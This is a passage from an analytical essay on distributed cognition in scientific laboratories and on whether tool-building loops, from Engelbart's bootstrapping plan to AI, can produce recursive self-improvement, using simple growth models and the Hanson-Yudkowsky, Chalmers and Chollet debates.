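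Giere compares this with a falling ball. We can calculate the ball's height at any moment from a formula, at least approximately, but the ball is not calculating anything. It contains no symbols and follows no rules for changing them. He thinks the same is true of particles in a detector. He also rejects the idea that the universe is a computer, which he compares with the earlier belief that the universe was a giant clock.

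In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (2003), Giere applies this view to the Hubble Space Telescope. He calls the telescope and its users a hybrid system, in which a physical part collects light, computers process the data, and a group of scientists interprets the images. This description seems to fit most laboratories better than Hutchins's. If collecting light counts as computing, it is hard to think of a physical process that doesn't, and then we learn nothing about a laboratory by calling it a computational system.

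### Who knows that the particle exists?

Knorr Cetina's best argument is that no member of a big experiment has all the evidence. Suppose one physicist can vouch for the detector but can't follow the statistics, and another can check the statistics but must trust the detector. Neither can justify the whole result alone, but the group can. Palermos supports the idea of a collective knower in *Active Externalism, Virtue Reliabilism and Scientific Knowledge*, using a theory on which knowledge depends on the knower's reliable abilities. If only the team can reliably detect a particle, then the knowledge seems to belong to the team.

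People can know things by relying on others. Someone who reads a good weather forecast may know that it will rain without being able to run the forecasting model. In the same way, each physicist can know that the particle exists because each has good reason to trust the colleagues who checked the other parts. Giere similarly argues that scientists are entitled to say they know the result because they know how reliable the apparatus and their colleagues are. We can describe what the group achieved by saying that an experiment has shown something, without naming who or what knows it.

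He adds that a result isn't scientific knowledge until it is public, so the members of a team may each briefly know something that isn't yet scientific knowledge. He concludes that the system that produces scientific knowledge is the whole scientific community, including the institutions that publish its work. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that we can pick out particular cognitive systems in space and time, because if every system that produces scientific knowledge includes the journals, the Indiana cyclotron and CERN are parts of the same system.

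Krist Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition* (2011), argues that Giere cannot have it both ways. Vaesen divides the work of the Hubble system into four steps:

1. Capture the data.
2. Send it to Earth.
3. Put it into a form that people can read.
4. Turn the data into knowledge.

If only people know things, the fourth step, turning data into knowledge, has to happen in a scientist's head. But according to Vaesen, this is the same job that Giere gives to the whole system. A watch keeps time although none of its parts does so alone. If one part did, the others would belong to some other device. So there are two systems, a telescope that produces data and a scientist who produces knowledge, which is the traditional picture that Giere wanted to replace.

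The fourth step is not quite the same job as the whole, however, because the scientist starts with data and the whole system starts with starlight. An oven likewise does only part of a bakery's job, even though both produce bread. Vaesen's second argument survives this objection. He says that if both pictures explain equally well what the telescope and the scientist do, we should keep the older one because it requires us to change less. Rupert used the same kind of argument against Otto's notebook, and it is equally hard to answer here.

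Giere replied in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* that Vaesen had misread the parity principle. Giere rejects that principle anyway, so he doesn't need people and instruments to play equal parts. He thinks scientific cognition is centred on people but not confined to them. This position is consistent, but it gives up the most radical part of Hutchins's approach, the idea that the cognitive system has no centre.

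Consiglio and Martínez Manrique (2021), in *Cognición distribuida*, explain why Giere was willing to apply "cognition" to groups and instruments but not "mind". He regarded cognition as a technical term that researchers may define as they find useful. Mind, belief and consciousness are everyday ideas that people already use to explain one another, and he thought applying them to a laboratory would confuse more than it helped. Consiglio and Martínez Manrique also say that he never really developed the idea of distributed cognition and that his papers on it are very repetitive.

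### Who was responsible for the telescope's mirror?

The Hubble telescope's first images, in 1990, were blurred. Engineers used them to work out that the maker had polished the main mirror precisely to the wrong shape, leaving it too flat near the edge by about a fiftieth of the width of a human hair. In December 1993, astronauts fitted new optics that cancelled the error.

The Hubble Space Telescope's mirror was the wrong shape because a lens in one of the testing devices was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Two other tests had shown signs of a fault before launch, but the people in charge of polishing dismissed them as less accurate. If a telescope and its makers form one system, responsibility for the mistake might seem to belong to the whole system, including the device that gave the wrong reading.

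Allan Hanson argues that people and artifacts often act together, so moral responsibility for what they do should be shared among them. Giere (2008) disagrees. The Hubble telescope's mirror would have been the right shape without the faulty testing device, but he argues that this is not enough to make the device responsible, even for someone who judges actions entirely by their consequences. In *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2006), which uses Hubble as its main example, he argues that people are the only agents in the system.

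Hanson is right that explaining the mistake requires knowing about the lens as well as the people. But only the people could decide to take the other tests more seriously next time, so holding them responsible might prevent another mistake, while blaming the device would have been useless. This is one reason to side with Giere on responsibility, whatever one thinks about knowledge.

### Do groups with machines think at all?

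Olle Blomberg raises a more basic doubt. He agrees that describing a navigation team as a computer can be useful, but asks why the computing should count as thinking. Sociologists already study organisations and their equipment, so cognitive scientists need a reason to take over the subject.

The philosopher John Haugeland suggested that we divide a system where the flow of information is narrow. The parts of a brain belong together because they exchange enormous amounts of information. By this test, a group and its tools would have a good claim to be one thinking system if they were as tightly connected as that and had only narrow links with the outside world. Blomberg points out that Hutchins's own example fails it. The sailor at the alidade is connected to the rest of the team by a telephone line, and sends only a few digits down it.

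ATLAS would probably fail the test too, since its members know one another's work mostly through meetings and reports. A student who spends all day adjusting a simulation and watching the result may pass more easily. So small systems built around one person are more likely to pass than the large collaborations in which Knorr Cetina found a collective knower.

Blomberg concludes that the case that groups think depends on showing that a group can be an agent, with goals and abilities of its own. Critics reply that we can explain what a group does by explaining what its members do and how they communicate. In a paper Blomberg discusses, Robert Rupert argues that the marks and words passing through a group are public symbols that sometimes prompt thoughts in somebody's head, rather than mental representations themselves.

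Blomberg tentatively suggests one way round this. A group might contain representations that guide what it does but that no member uses as representations. Suppose people in a laboratory always put a chemical back at the front of the shelf after a successful experiment, because they expect to need it again, and at the back after a failure, because they don't. New students take whatever is nearest. The order of the bottles represents past success and affects which experiments the group tries next, though nobody thinks of the shelf as a record.

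The shelf makes the idea of a group's own representation easier to understand, but it doesn't refute Rupert, who could explain everything about the shelf by describing what each person does with the bottles. As with the toolmaker's notebook, the order of the bottles is equally good or bad at leading students to good experiments whichever description we choose.

### Do laboratories get better at discovery?

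Giere says that how well a cognitive system does its job is largely an empirical question, and that a system may be good at one job and bad at another. A low-energy cyclotron can't reveal much about elementary particles, but it can measure some properties of heavy nuclei very precisely. He did not measure how well the Indiana physicists worked, and neither Nersessian nor Knorr Cetina measured how often their groups made discoveries.

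Unlike most studies of this kind, Knorr Cetina's compared two sciences. It looked at how physicists and biologists organise their work and who counts as the knower in each field. She didn't count discoveries, and a difference in the counts wouldn't have shown that one way of organising people was better, because the two fields also differ in their costs, their questions and the size of their equipment.

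Another problem is that these cases are all successes. The neural engineering laboratory had a breakthrough, CERN found the particle it was looking for, and Hubble produced spectacular images once astronauts had repaired it. Plenty of other laboratories must have built simulations that taught them nothing. Without studying some of those, we can't tell whether building and rebuilding devices makes discoveries more likely, or whether researchers just prefer to write about groups that succeeded.

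Vaesen raises a related complaint about an early paper from Nersessian's project, by Lisa Osbeck and Nersessian. He says it shows that researchers can describe a laboratory in terms of distributed cognition, but not that doing so explains more. Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, think it is wrong to expect distributed cognition to provide that extra explanation. They regard it as a guide to where researchers should look, which includes instruments and written symbols as well as people. Like Hutchins, they don't expect it to make predictions by itself.

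The idea has clearly been useful as a guide. Someone who interviewed only the student with the simulation, or examined only the program, would have missed how the pattern on the screen changed what the group did with the living cells. But to find out whether such a group is an upgraded improver, researchers would have to follow it through several rounds of rebuilding and record how long each useful change took to find. They would also need to compare it with similar laboratories that bought their equipment ready-made, in case the whole field was speeding up. Small laboratories that often rebuild their own devices would give an answer sooner than a big physics experiment, whose detector takes many years to build.

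## What would make people with tools better at improving their tools?

When a laboratory rebuilds its own devices, the researchers are changing tools that help them think. Such loops are very common. A blacksmith, for example, can use a hammer to make a better hammer. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark that if recursive self-improvement meant only that a technology contributes to its own improvement, the term could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. The important question is how much each improvement helps with the next one. To answer it, we have to decide who or what is doing the improving, and then how to measure the help.

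### Engelbart's unit of analysis

The engineer Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, planned a loop of this kind at a time when programmers rarely worked directly at a computer. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, asked how people could become better at solving complex problems. He treated a person as one system with four "augmentation means":

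- Artifacts, which are physical objects, including those for handling symbols.
- Language, meaning the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols for them.
- Methodology, or the procedures and strategies a person follows.
- Training, which makes the person good enough with the other three to use them.

Douglas Engelbart called a person working with tools an H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Long multiplication, for example, requires Arabic numerals, paper, the procedure of working in columns, and some years of school.

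Engelbart at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier" because he wanted to match people's existing intelligence better to their problems, not to make them more intelligent. He later accepted it as describing the intelligence of the whole system, with the person's native intelligence unchanged. This is close to Norman's system view of the shopkeeper and her checklist, and it doesn't require deciding whether the checklist is part of her mind.

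Engelbart studied the whole system because a change in one part can make changes in other parts worthwhile. He imagined a writing machine with a pencil-shaped reader that copies lines from old drafts. At first, it only saves typing. But once rearranging a draft is easy, the writer can try several orders for an argument. She may then start keeping files of passages to reuse, and adopt more complicated ways of working that depend on those files. Someone who timed only her typing would miss most of the benefit, and a writer who got the machine but kept her old habits would gain little except faster typing.

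### A plan to improve the process of improvement

Engelbart proposed to go after the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the next ones. He recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because a programmer can work alone on realistic problems. It is also easy to check whether a program works, so improvements would be easier to measure than in most other complex jobs. He added that the researchers building the new tools would do a lot of programming themselves, so they would be developing better tools "for a class to which they themselves belong". He called this the plan's "regenerative" feature.

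Engelbart planned for four to six people to get better at whatever kind of programming their research turned out to need. They would build rough tools quickly and use them to build the next ones, while someone monitored overall progress. Engelbart thought that real gains would be obvious without sophisticated measurement. If none had appeared after a year or so, the group should work more scientifically. If the idea succeeded, one group would keep making tools for the toolmakers, and another would turn the results into systems for the outside world.

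Nearly thirty years later, Engelbart and Engelbart (1991), in *Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century*, applied the same idea to companies by dividing their work into three activities. In an accounting office, activity A would be doing the accounts. Activity B would be improving how the office does them, for example by designing a better ledger. Activity C would be improving activity B, perhaps by finding a quicker way to try out new ledgers and get staff to adopt the good ones. An office with only A and B may keep improving, but it needs something like C to become an upgraded improver.

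Engelbart and Engelbart advise working on skills that all three activities need, such as spotting problems and recording lessons, because improving one of these skills helps all three. They also say that tools account for only a small part of an organisation's abilities, and that many companies had bought new technology without developing methods to go with it. In a later talk, Engelbart complained that people who fund innovation use short-sighted criteria, and asked them to invest in "an improvement infrastructure".

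All this is a plan, not evidence that the plan works. The most impressive figures in the 1962 report come from a fictional demonstrator called Joe, who says that three people with the new computer system are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. Even if this were a real and accurate estimate, it would measure how well the team solves problems in general, not how much faster it could build the next system.

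### Which gains can people reinvest?

Engelbart got to lead a team that in 1968 showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Forty years later, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about why the team hadn't gone on to outpace everyone else. Their blog posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

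Hanson says one tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Tools can aid each other in a circle, and when the circle is short and the aid is strong, they may all improve quickly, though such bursts usually end. Engelbart's team seemed to have ideal conditions for a burst. Its members were skilled, they had a new and powerful kind of tool, and they understood early what it could do. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson says its tools did not seem to make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. His explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

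The team's fate is weak evidence about Engelbart's idea, because a group without money will stop improving its tools however good they are, and Hanson doesn't measure how fast this group worked. But its fate does suggest that a good idea, a head start and a loop are not enough.

Yudkowsky thinks "reinvestable improvement" is what counts, meaning a gain that goes into better tools which people can use to make still better tools. He says office work doesn't qualify, because clerks who process insurance claims faster haven't made it any easier to write better software. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10 percent more productive, "even at the task of creating better computer tools". The last part is a good question because Engelbart had chosen programmers for their ability to reinvest their gains, so Yudkowsky's point about clerks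 doesn't apply to Engelbart's plan.

One of Yudkowsky's two better arguments is that people overestimate how much of their thinking they can see. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting is better than retyping, but a word processor can't help with the hidden work of thinking up good sentences and good arguments. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work is struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20 percent would actually be 2 percent.

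The other argument is that a small group gets most of its progress from outside. If a company creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its staff 50 percent more productive speeds up the total by only half a percent, because the other 99 percent arrives no faster.

These figures are assumptions, and Yudkowsky admits he read heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart. The argument about outside progress is a convincing reason to think one small team won't outrun the world. It doesn't rule out the whole world speeding up, because if every company adopts the new tools, the 50 percent applies to everybody's share. The argument about hidden work is more general, since a community of toolmakers also consists of people with ordinary brains.

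Yudkowsky illustrates the difference by imagining a mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with every click. That mouse would also have made Engelbart better at the hidden part of the work, including the part involved in designing a better mouse.

### A simple growth model

A small equation helps to show how much depends on reinvestment. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data about real tools. Let *T* be the quality of somebody's tools and *t* the time that has passed. Then suppose that the tools improve at the rate

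```
dT/dt = k × T^φ
```

The constant *k* sets the rate of improvement at the start, when *T* is 1. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much having better tools speeds up further improvement. Making the tools twice as good multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^φ. If φ = 0, this factor is 1, so better tools don't help at all. The factor is about 1.4 for φ = 0.5, 2 for φ = 1, and 4 for φ = 2.

In the table, *T* starts at 1. The last three columns give the time each doubling of *T* takes, in units of 1/*k*. If *k* is 0.1 per year, for example, one unit is ten years, and *kt* reaches 0.9 after nine years.

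| φ | Formula for *T* | *T* when *kt* = 0.9 | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + *kt* | 1.9 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | (1 + *kt*/2)² | 2.1 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | e^(*kt*) | 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *kt*) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With φ = 0.5, the toolmaker is an upgraded improver. By the time *kt* is 0.9, her tools are improving 1.45 times as fast as they were at the start, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before. With φ = 1, every doubling takes the same time, as with money at compound interest. With φ = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Measured in *kt*, the doublings take 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1, so the formula gives infinitely good tools at *kt* = 1. No real tool is infinitely good, so something missing from the equation would have to stop the process before then.

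People get better at improving their tools as the tools improve if φ is above 0. But growth that keeps speeding up by itself in percentage terms, as in Good's argument, requires φ to be above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use this second condition in a model of AI research. They call φ an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when the technology gets 1 percent better and everything else, such as the number of researchers, stays the same. Below 1, growth fizzles out, and above 1 it becomes a "self-sustaining acceleration". They report that estimates for traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, are well below 1.

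Later improvements are usually harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An estimate of φ from an industry's history therefore combines the help from better tools with the growing difficulty of the work. Suppose a toolmaker's first improvement took her ten days. Her next one is harder and would take twenty days with the old tools, but takes twelve with the new ones. The new tools have made her better at improving tools, but her records show only that the second improvement took two days longer than the first.

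Fast progress doesn't prove that φ is high, either. An employer who doubles the number of toolmakers may double *k*, which halves all the times in the table. But with φ = 0.5, each doubling of *T* would still take about 1.4 times as long as the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same point with a more detailed model, in which extra money, computers or effort can speed up research without making it self-amplifying. The paper adds that a self-amplifying process may at first look like ordinary progress. In the simple equation, too, when *kt* is 0.3, *T* is 1.32 for φ = 0.5, 1.35 for φ = 1 and 1.43 for φ = 2, and it would take very good measurements to tell these apart.

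### The limit set by unaided work

In the table φ stays the same as the tools improve, but Yudkowsky's argument about hidden work gives a reason to expect it to fall. Suppose an improvement takes a toolmaker 100 hours. She spends 20 of them deciding what to try, with no help from any tool, and 80 measuring, drawing and cutting. New tools make the 80 hours' work ten times as fast, so it takes 8 hours. The whole job now takes 28 hours, and she is 100/28, or about 3.6, times as fast. In general the gain is

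```
S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/a)
```

where *s* is the share of the original work that the tools don't speed up, and *a* is how many times faster they make the rest. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Here *s* is 0.2 and *a* is 10. If the tools became another ten times faster, the gain would rise only to 4.8, and it can never pass 5, because the 20 hours of deciding remain.

Yudkowsky's typewriter example fits this formula. If a sixth of a writer's work was fighting the typewriter, a machine that removed all of that work would make her 20 percent faster. If it was only a sixtieth, the same machine would make her less than 2 percent faster.

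The brain's fixed capacity appears directly in this second formula: *s* isn't zero because some of the work has to go through a brain that is no faster than before. In the growth equation, the brain appears only indirectly. Its speed helps to set *k*, and its limits hold φ down.

Suppose that the toolmaker improves her tools at the rate *k* × *S*, and that *a* is simply *T*, so tools that are ten times as good do the 80 hours' work ten times as fast. At the start, a 1 percent improvement in her tools speeds up her next improvement by about 0.8 percent, so φ is 0.8. It falls to 0.29 when *T* is 10 and to 0.04 when *T* is 100. Her rate of improvement levels off near five times what it was at the start. From then on, her tools get better by nearly the same amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage, so there is no explosion.

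This result depends on *s* staying at 0.2, but *s* can change. If she finds a tool that does half the deciding almost instantly, *s* falls to about 0.1 and the limit rises from 5 to 10. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, conclude from US data that the main benefit of automation has come from this kind of replacement, in which quickly improving machines take over more and more tasks from slowly improving people. For individual tasks, they find that machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's.

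People disagree about how soon replacement removes the limit. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks the vast majority of such weak links would have to disappear before economic growth could accelerate. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) says forecasts by economists and AI optimists differ so much largely because economists regard weak links as serious constraints.

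Engelbart was optimistic. He doubted that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness, and he expected new language and methods to help with the thinking itself. Norman's square of digits supports him because it helps with work that seemed to belong to the unaided brain, by letting players look instead of add. So tools can reduce how much of the work depends on the brain's weakest abilities, even though its capacity may be fixed. Still, nobody has found a similar aid for every problem, and it often takes a clever person to find one.

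A machine that could redesign its own thinking would not be limited by a fixed brain. For this sort of reason, Yudkowsky, in *New report*, wants economists to model an explosion of intelligence separately from a general acceleration of technology. The machine could speed up the deciding as well as the cutting, and *s* in the formulas could fall towards zero.

### Testing a shopping list, a microscope and a compiler

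A tool that turns its users into upgraded improvers should pass three tests:

1. Somebody uses it to make or improve tools.
2. It helps with a part of that work that would otherwise take a lot of effort.
3. The same people can then make a comparable further improvement with less work than they would have needed without it.

The last test is close to what *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls positive "recursive gain", in which a system helps build a successor that is better at improving things, because it needs less effort for the same gain or gets a bigger gain from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement also requires the gains to continue from one successor to the next. Both tests measure effort, not calendar time. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can speed up when more people work in parallel, even though each improvement takes more effort than before.

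The three tests apply to how a tool is used, not to the object itself. A shopping list fails the first test because it helps someone remember what to buy but doesn't make the next list easier to write. A toolmaker's list of failed designs could pass all three, even though it is also just ink on paper.

Whether a microscope helps people make better microscopes depends on who uses it. A biologist might use one to study pond water, while a lens grinder can use one to find the scratches in a new lens and make a better lens for the next microscope. But finding scratches sooner won't make much difference if most of the effort goes into designing the lenses and getting good glass.

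Microscopes can also lead to better microscopes by longer routes. People use microscopes to inspect computer chips, chips to run design software, and design software to plan better lenses. In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, a route's strength is the product of its links' strengths, so one weak link makes the whole route weak. If the links have strengths of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the route's strength is only 0.04. But the strengths of separate routes are added together, so many weak routes might have a noticeable combined effect.

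A compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run, is the best candidate of the three. Programmers can use one compiler to build the next, and some compilers also rewrite programs to run faster. Yudkowsky considers what happens if such a compiler rewrites itself. It gets faster once, and running it on itself again adds little or nothing. Even if it could use the time it saved to look for further savings, the gains would soon shrink. It might be 20 percent faster after the first round, 24 percent after the second and 24.8 percent after the third, but it would never pass 25 percent, because each round adds only a fifth as much as the one before.

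People who write compilers don't gain much from a faster compiler. If they spend a tenth of their time waiting for the compiler, one that worked instantly would make them only 11 percent faster. They gain far more from writing in a readable language, which saves them from working out every machine instruction and probably from many mistakes. Yudkowsky accepts that people use programming languages to write better ones, but doubts that such gains compound into very much.

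Compilers clearly pass the first test and very probably the second. For the third, experimenters would have to ask two equally skilled groups to make the same improvement to a compiler, one group using current tools and the other using much older ones. If the group with current tools needed less work, that would show an upgrade. To find out whether the upgrades continue, they would have to repeat the comparison over several generations of tools.

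### What the model leaves out

The growth equation treats the quality of a tool as a single number, and the choice of number can make φ look higher or lower. A chip held a few thousand transistors in the early 1970s, and large chips now hold many billions. If we count doublings, each researcher now achieves less than an eighteenth as much as before, by the figures of Bloom and colleagues, but if we count transistors added, each achieves many thousands of times more. A better measure is something that matters to the people who use the tools, such as what it costs them to do a fixed set of tasks equally well. Burtsev uses a measure of this kind.

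The equation also assumes that every improvement is real, permanent and put to use immediately. In practice, toolmakers adopt some bad changes along with the good ones, for example when they can no longer judge an AI assistant's suggestions. Improvements can also be lost, as when sailors leave a navigation team and take what they know with them. Other shortages can matter as much as slow thinking. A toolmaker who has no steel, for example, can't test even very good designs.

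Burtsev includes some of this in his model, which covers a whole research system, including its people. He multiplies the possible gain from an improvement by the fraction that survives testing and adoption, then divides by how fast the work is getting harder. Suppose one step of progress could make a workshop 9 percent more productive at research, but only two thirds of that gain survives, leaving 6 percent. If each step also makes the next one 10 percent harder, the result is 0.6. Because this is below 1, the effect of any extra step shrinks from one round to the next.

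The delay between rounds of improvement also matters. If a new tool takes two years to reach the people who make tools, working harder during those two years can't start the next round sooner. This is one reason to expect more improvement from a compiler, which a programmer can start using the same afternoon, than from a particle detector.

Finally, the equation describes one improver, while most toolmakers learn from others. Suppose two workshops each have a result of 0.6 on their own, and each also picks up 0.5 of a step from every step the other takes. Each extra step then produces 1.1 steps' worth of effect across the two workshops, so their gains grow from round to round, though neither could sustain that growth alone. Burtsev shows that this can happen with any number of groups. Someone who studied each workshop separately would then wrongly conclude that the pair's gains were dying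 out.

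## Have tools already made humanity a self-improving mind?

Several writers think humanity has been improving itself for thousands of years, with each person's tools helping others to make better ones. In the same way, two workshops that learn from each other can sustain growth that neither could manage alone. These writers argue that if much of human intelligence lies in our tools, then self-improvement is old and gradual, and AI is only its latest stage. Even if this account is right about the past, it may be wrong about AI.

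### Civilisation as the improver

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made this argument in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 essay in the *New Yorker*. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang thinks that the idea of programs endlessly designing better versions of themselves looks less plausible the more closely we examine its assumptions. In a passage that *Until Its Time Comes* quotes, he says that recursive self-improvement takes place "at the level of human civilization as a whole". One way to set out the argument is:

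1. Tools for thinking help people to invent better tools for thinking.
2. The inventors' own intelligence stays much the same.
3. So the thing that improves itself is civilisation, not an individual mind.
4. A program is like an individual mind in this respect, so it won't keep making itself smarter.

The first three steps seem right if "intelligence" means unaided ability. Arabic numerals let people do long multiplication far more easily without making anyone's brain better. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly reserves "intelligence" for what one person's mind can do, and uses "techne" for problem-solving more broadly, including help from technology.

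The last step is much weaker. People can't rewrite their own brains, and they can pass on what they know only by teaching, which is slow. A program may be able to rewrite itself and pass on what it knows quickly. It can also run as thousands of copies that share their work, so it might resemble a civilisation more than an individual.

Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, goes further than Chiang and says the explosion has already begun. He argues that Good's idea requires only an intelligent system that can modify itself, not an ultraintelligent machine, and that people and their machines already form such a system. For instance, nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Tyler doesn't expect a sudden speed-up when people finally drop out of the process, because by then machines will be writing most of the code and people will be reviewing it less and less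 often as they come to trust it.

But even if people withdraw from the work gradually, its speed could still jump at the end. Suppose a machine takes one minute to write a change to a program and a person takes 59 minutes to review it, so each change takes an hour. If people review only one change in ten, the average falls to 6.9 minutes. If they then stop reviewing, it falls to one minute, and that last step makes the work nearly seven times as fast. If they had first cut back to one review in a hundred, the last step would have made it only about 1.6 times as fast. We can't tell from the long history of people working with machines which of these will happen.

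In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the related claim that accumulated tools and knowledge, rather than biology, have already made modern humans superintelligent compared with their ancestors before technology. They regard AI as another such tool.

Comparisons like this depend on which tools each side may use. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, note that human performance improves with better tools, so it is not a fixed benchmark. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligent machine at any task by building one and having it do the work. The report therefore fixes the tools by requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Modern people may be superintelligent compared with cave dwellers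 and still fall far short of such a machine.

### Does superhuman intelligence need people?

Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2012. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence depends on interaction with the world, including other people and their culture.
2. A machine that improves itself in isolation lacks this interaction.
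3. So superhuman intelligence can arise only in a network of people and machines.

Chalmers and Clark invented Otto and his notebook, but in a reply to commentaries on his article about the singularity, Chalmers says that AI can simply include bodies and culture if they are crucial to intelligence. Engineers could put an AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. He grants that simulating both may take more resources than simulating a brain alone. Heylighen also suggests that a lack of values could slow an intelligence explosion, because values need a rich environment. Chalmers answers that this isn't a problem for an AI that has one.

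This is a good reply, because Heylighen's first two premises show at most that a machine can't become superintelligent in isolation. To conclude that the network must include people, he also has to show that machines couldn't interact with the world and one another without people. The extended-mind thesis doesn't show this. By the parity principle, if a notebook can be part of Otto's mind, a database should be able to be part of a machine's.

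Large language models have also picked up a great deal of culture without a childhood or a body, contrary to the worry that AI would lack it. They learn from the accumulated products of human social thinking, as Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) point out in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. Heylighen was partly right, because these models did not become capable in isolation but depended on what billions of people had written. But an AI that has already learned from those people may not need them in the same way again.

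Chalmers's guesses about AI now look cautious. He thought brain emulation, meaning a detailed simulation of a brain, was the best argument that human-level AI was possible. He allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual brain cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted these were rough guesses. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues thought human-level AI might be possible within a decade or less. Language models also took a different route, learning from human culture without anyone simulating a brain first.

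### How quickly can culture make people smarter?

Robin Hanson's objection to Chalmers was almost the opposite of Heylighen's. He complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence is growing anyway. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points per decade (the Flynn effect), and culture keeps developing. Hanson argued that these trends would produce superintelligence by themselves, given enough time.

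Chalmers replies that timing matters. By superintelligence he means something as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse, and he thinks AI could get there within centuries. If the Flynn effect continued at three points per decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which would be remarkable but far smaller than the gap between a person and a mouse. Chalmers grants that economic and cultural development may be more powerful than the Flynn effect, but he sees little reason to think it could make a whole community that much more intelligent within centuries.

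Hanson had observed that humanity's abilities grew by about that much over the past 100,000 years. To grow that much again in 300 years, they would have to grow more than 300 times as fast. Chalmers says that Hanson gives no argument for such a speed-up. Growth accelerated with farming and again with industry, so another acceleration is possible. But the most obvious cause now would be AI, and in that case Hanson's ordinary cultural growth would look much like Chalmers's explosion.

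A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks gave him a version of Good's argument in which the improvement comes from culture. If we could train someone to teach better than anyone else, that person could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that it would. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the brain's capacity probably limits how far the process can go. He suggests that AI design may differ because a designer can change the system's capacity as well as what it knows.

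The teaching explosion shows why humanity's past is a poor guide to AI. For thousands of years, people have improved their schools, books and notation while using much the same brains. Their progress is evidence of how fast a system improves when one important part stays fixed, but AI might change that part.

### Chollet's steady civilisation

François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, gave the most detailed version of the argument from tools in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which appeared on the website of the research institute he co-founded. Chollet's main argument is:

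1. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in things like books, computers, mathematics and science.
2. People have long used these things to make better ones, so civilisation is already improving itself.
3. This has produced only steady, roughly linear progress.
4. AI will be another part of the same system.
5. So AI won't cause an explosion, and progress will stay roughly linear.

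Chollet supports the third premise by arguing that physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He also claims that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially, meaning by a constant percentage in each period. Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has done so. He broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent science, but blames bureaucracy for the failure of progress to speed up.

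They are partly talking about different things. According to Genewein and colleagues, the amount of computing that a dollar buys has grown by about half every year for six decades, a more than ten-billion-fold increase. So Chollet's general claim about growth is false. But discoveries could still arrive at a steady rate if each one takes more computing and more researchers than the last. In that case, his third premise would describe how fast science advances when the number of researchers grows at its usual pace, but not what happens if AI suddenly supplies a hundred times as many.

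Yudkowsky's most general objection is that something having happened before doesn't mean it will go the same way again. Chollet says that military empires and personal investments also use their gains to grow further, but don't grow explosively. Yudkowsky answers that a nuclear bomb is a feedback loop too, but a much faster one. His point is fair, although it doesn't show that AI is more like a bomb than an investment.

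In his 2008 blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky claimed more boldly that a process that makes progress should either fizzle out or explode once it starts working on itself, and that steady progress at a human pace is extremely unlikely. This claim is too strong, because in the simple growth model any value of φ between 0 and 1 gives improvement that never stops and never explodes. Chollet's steady future is therefore possible, though he hasn't shown that it is likely.

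### Are brains holding research back?

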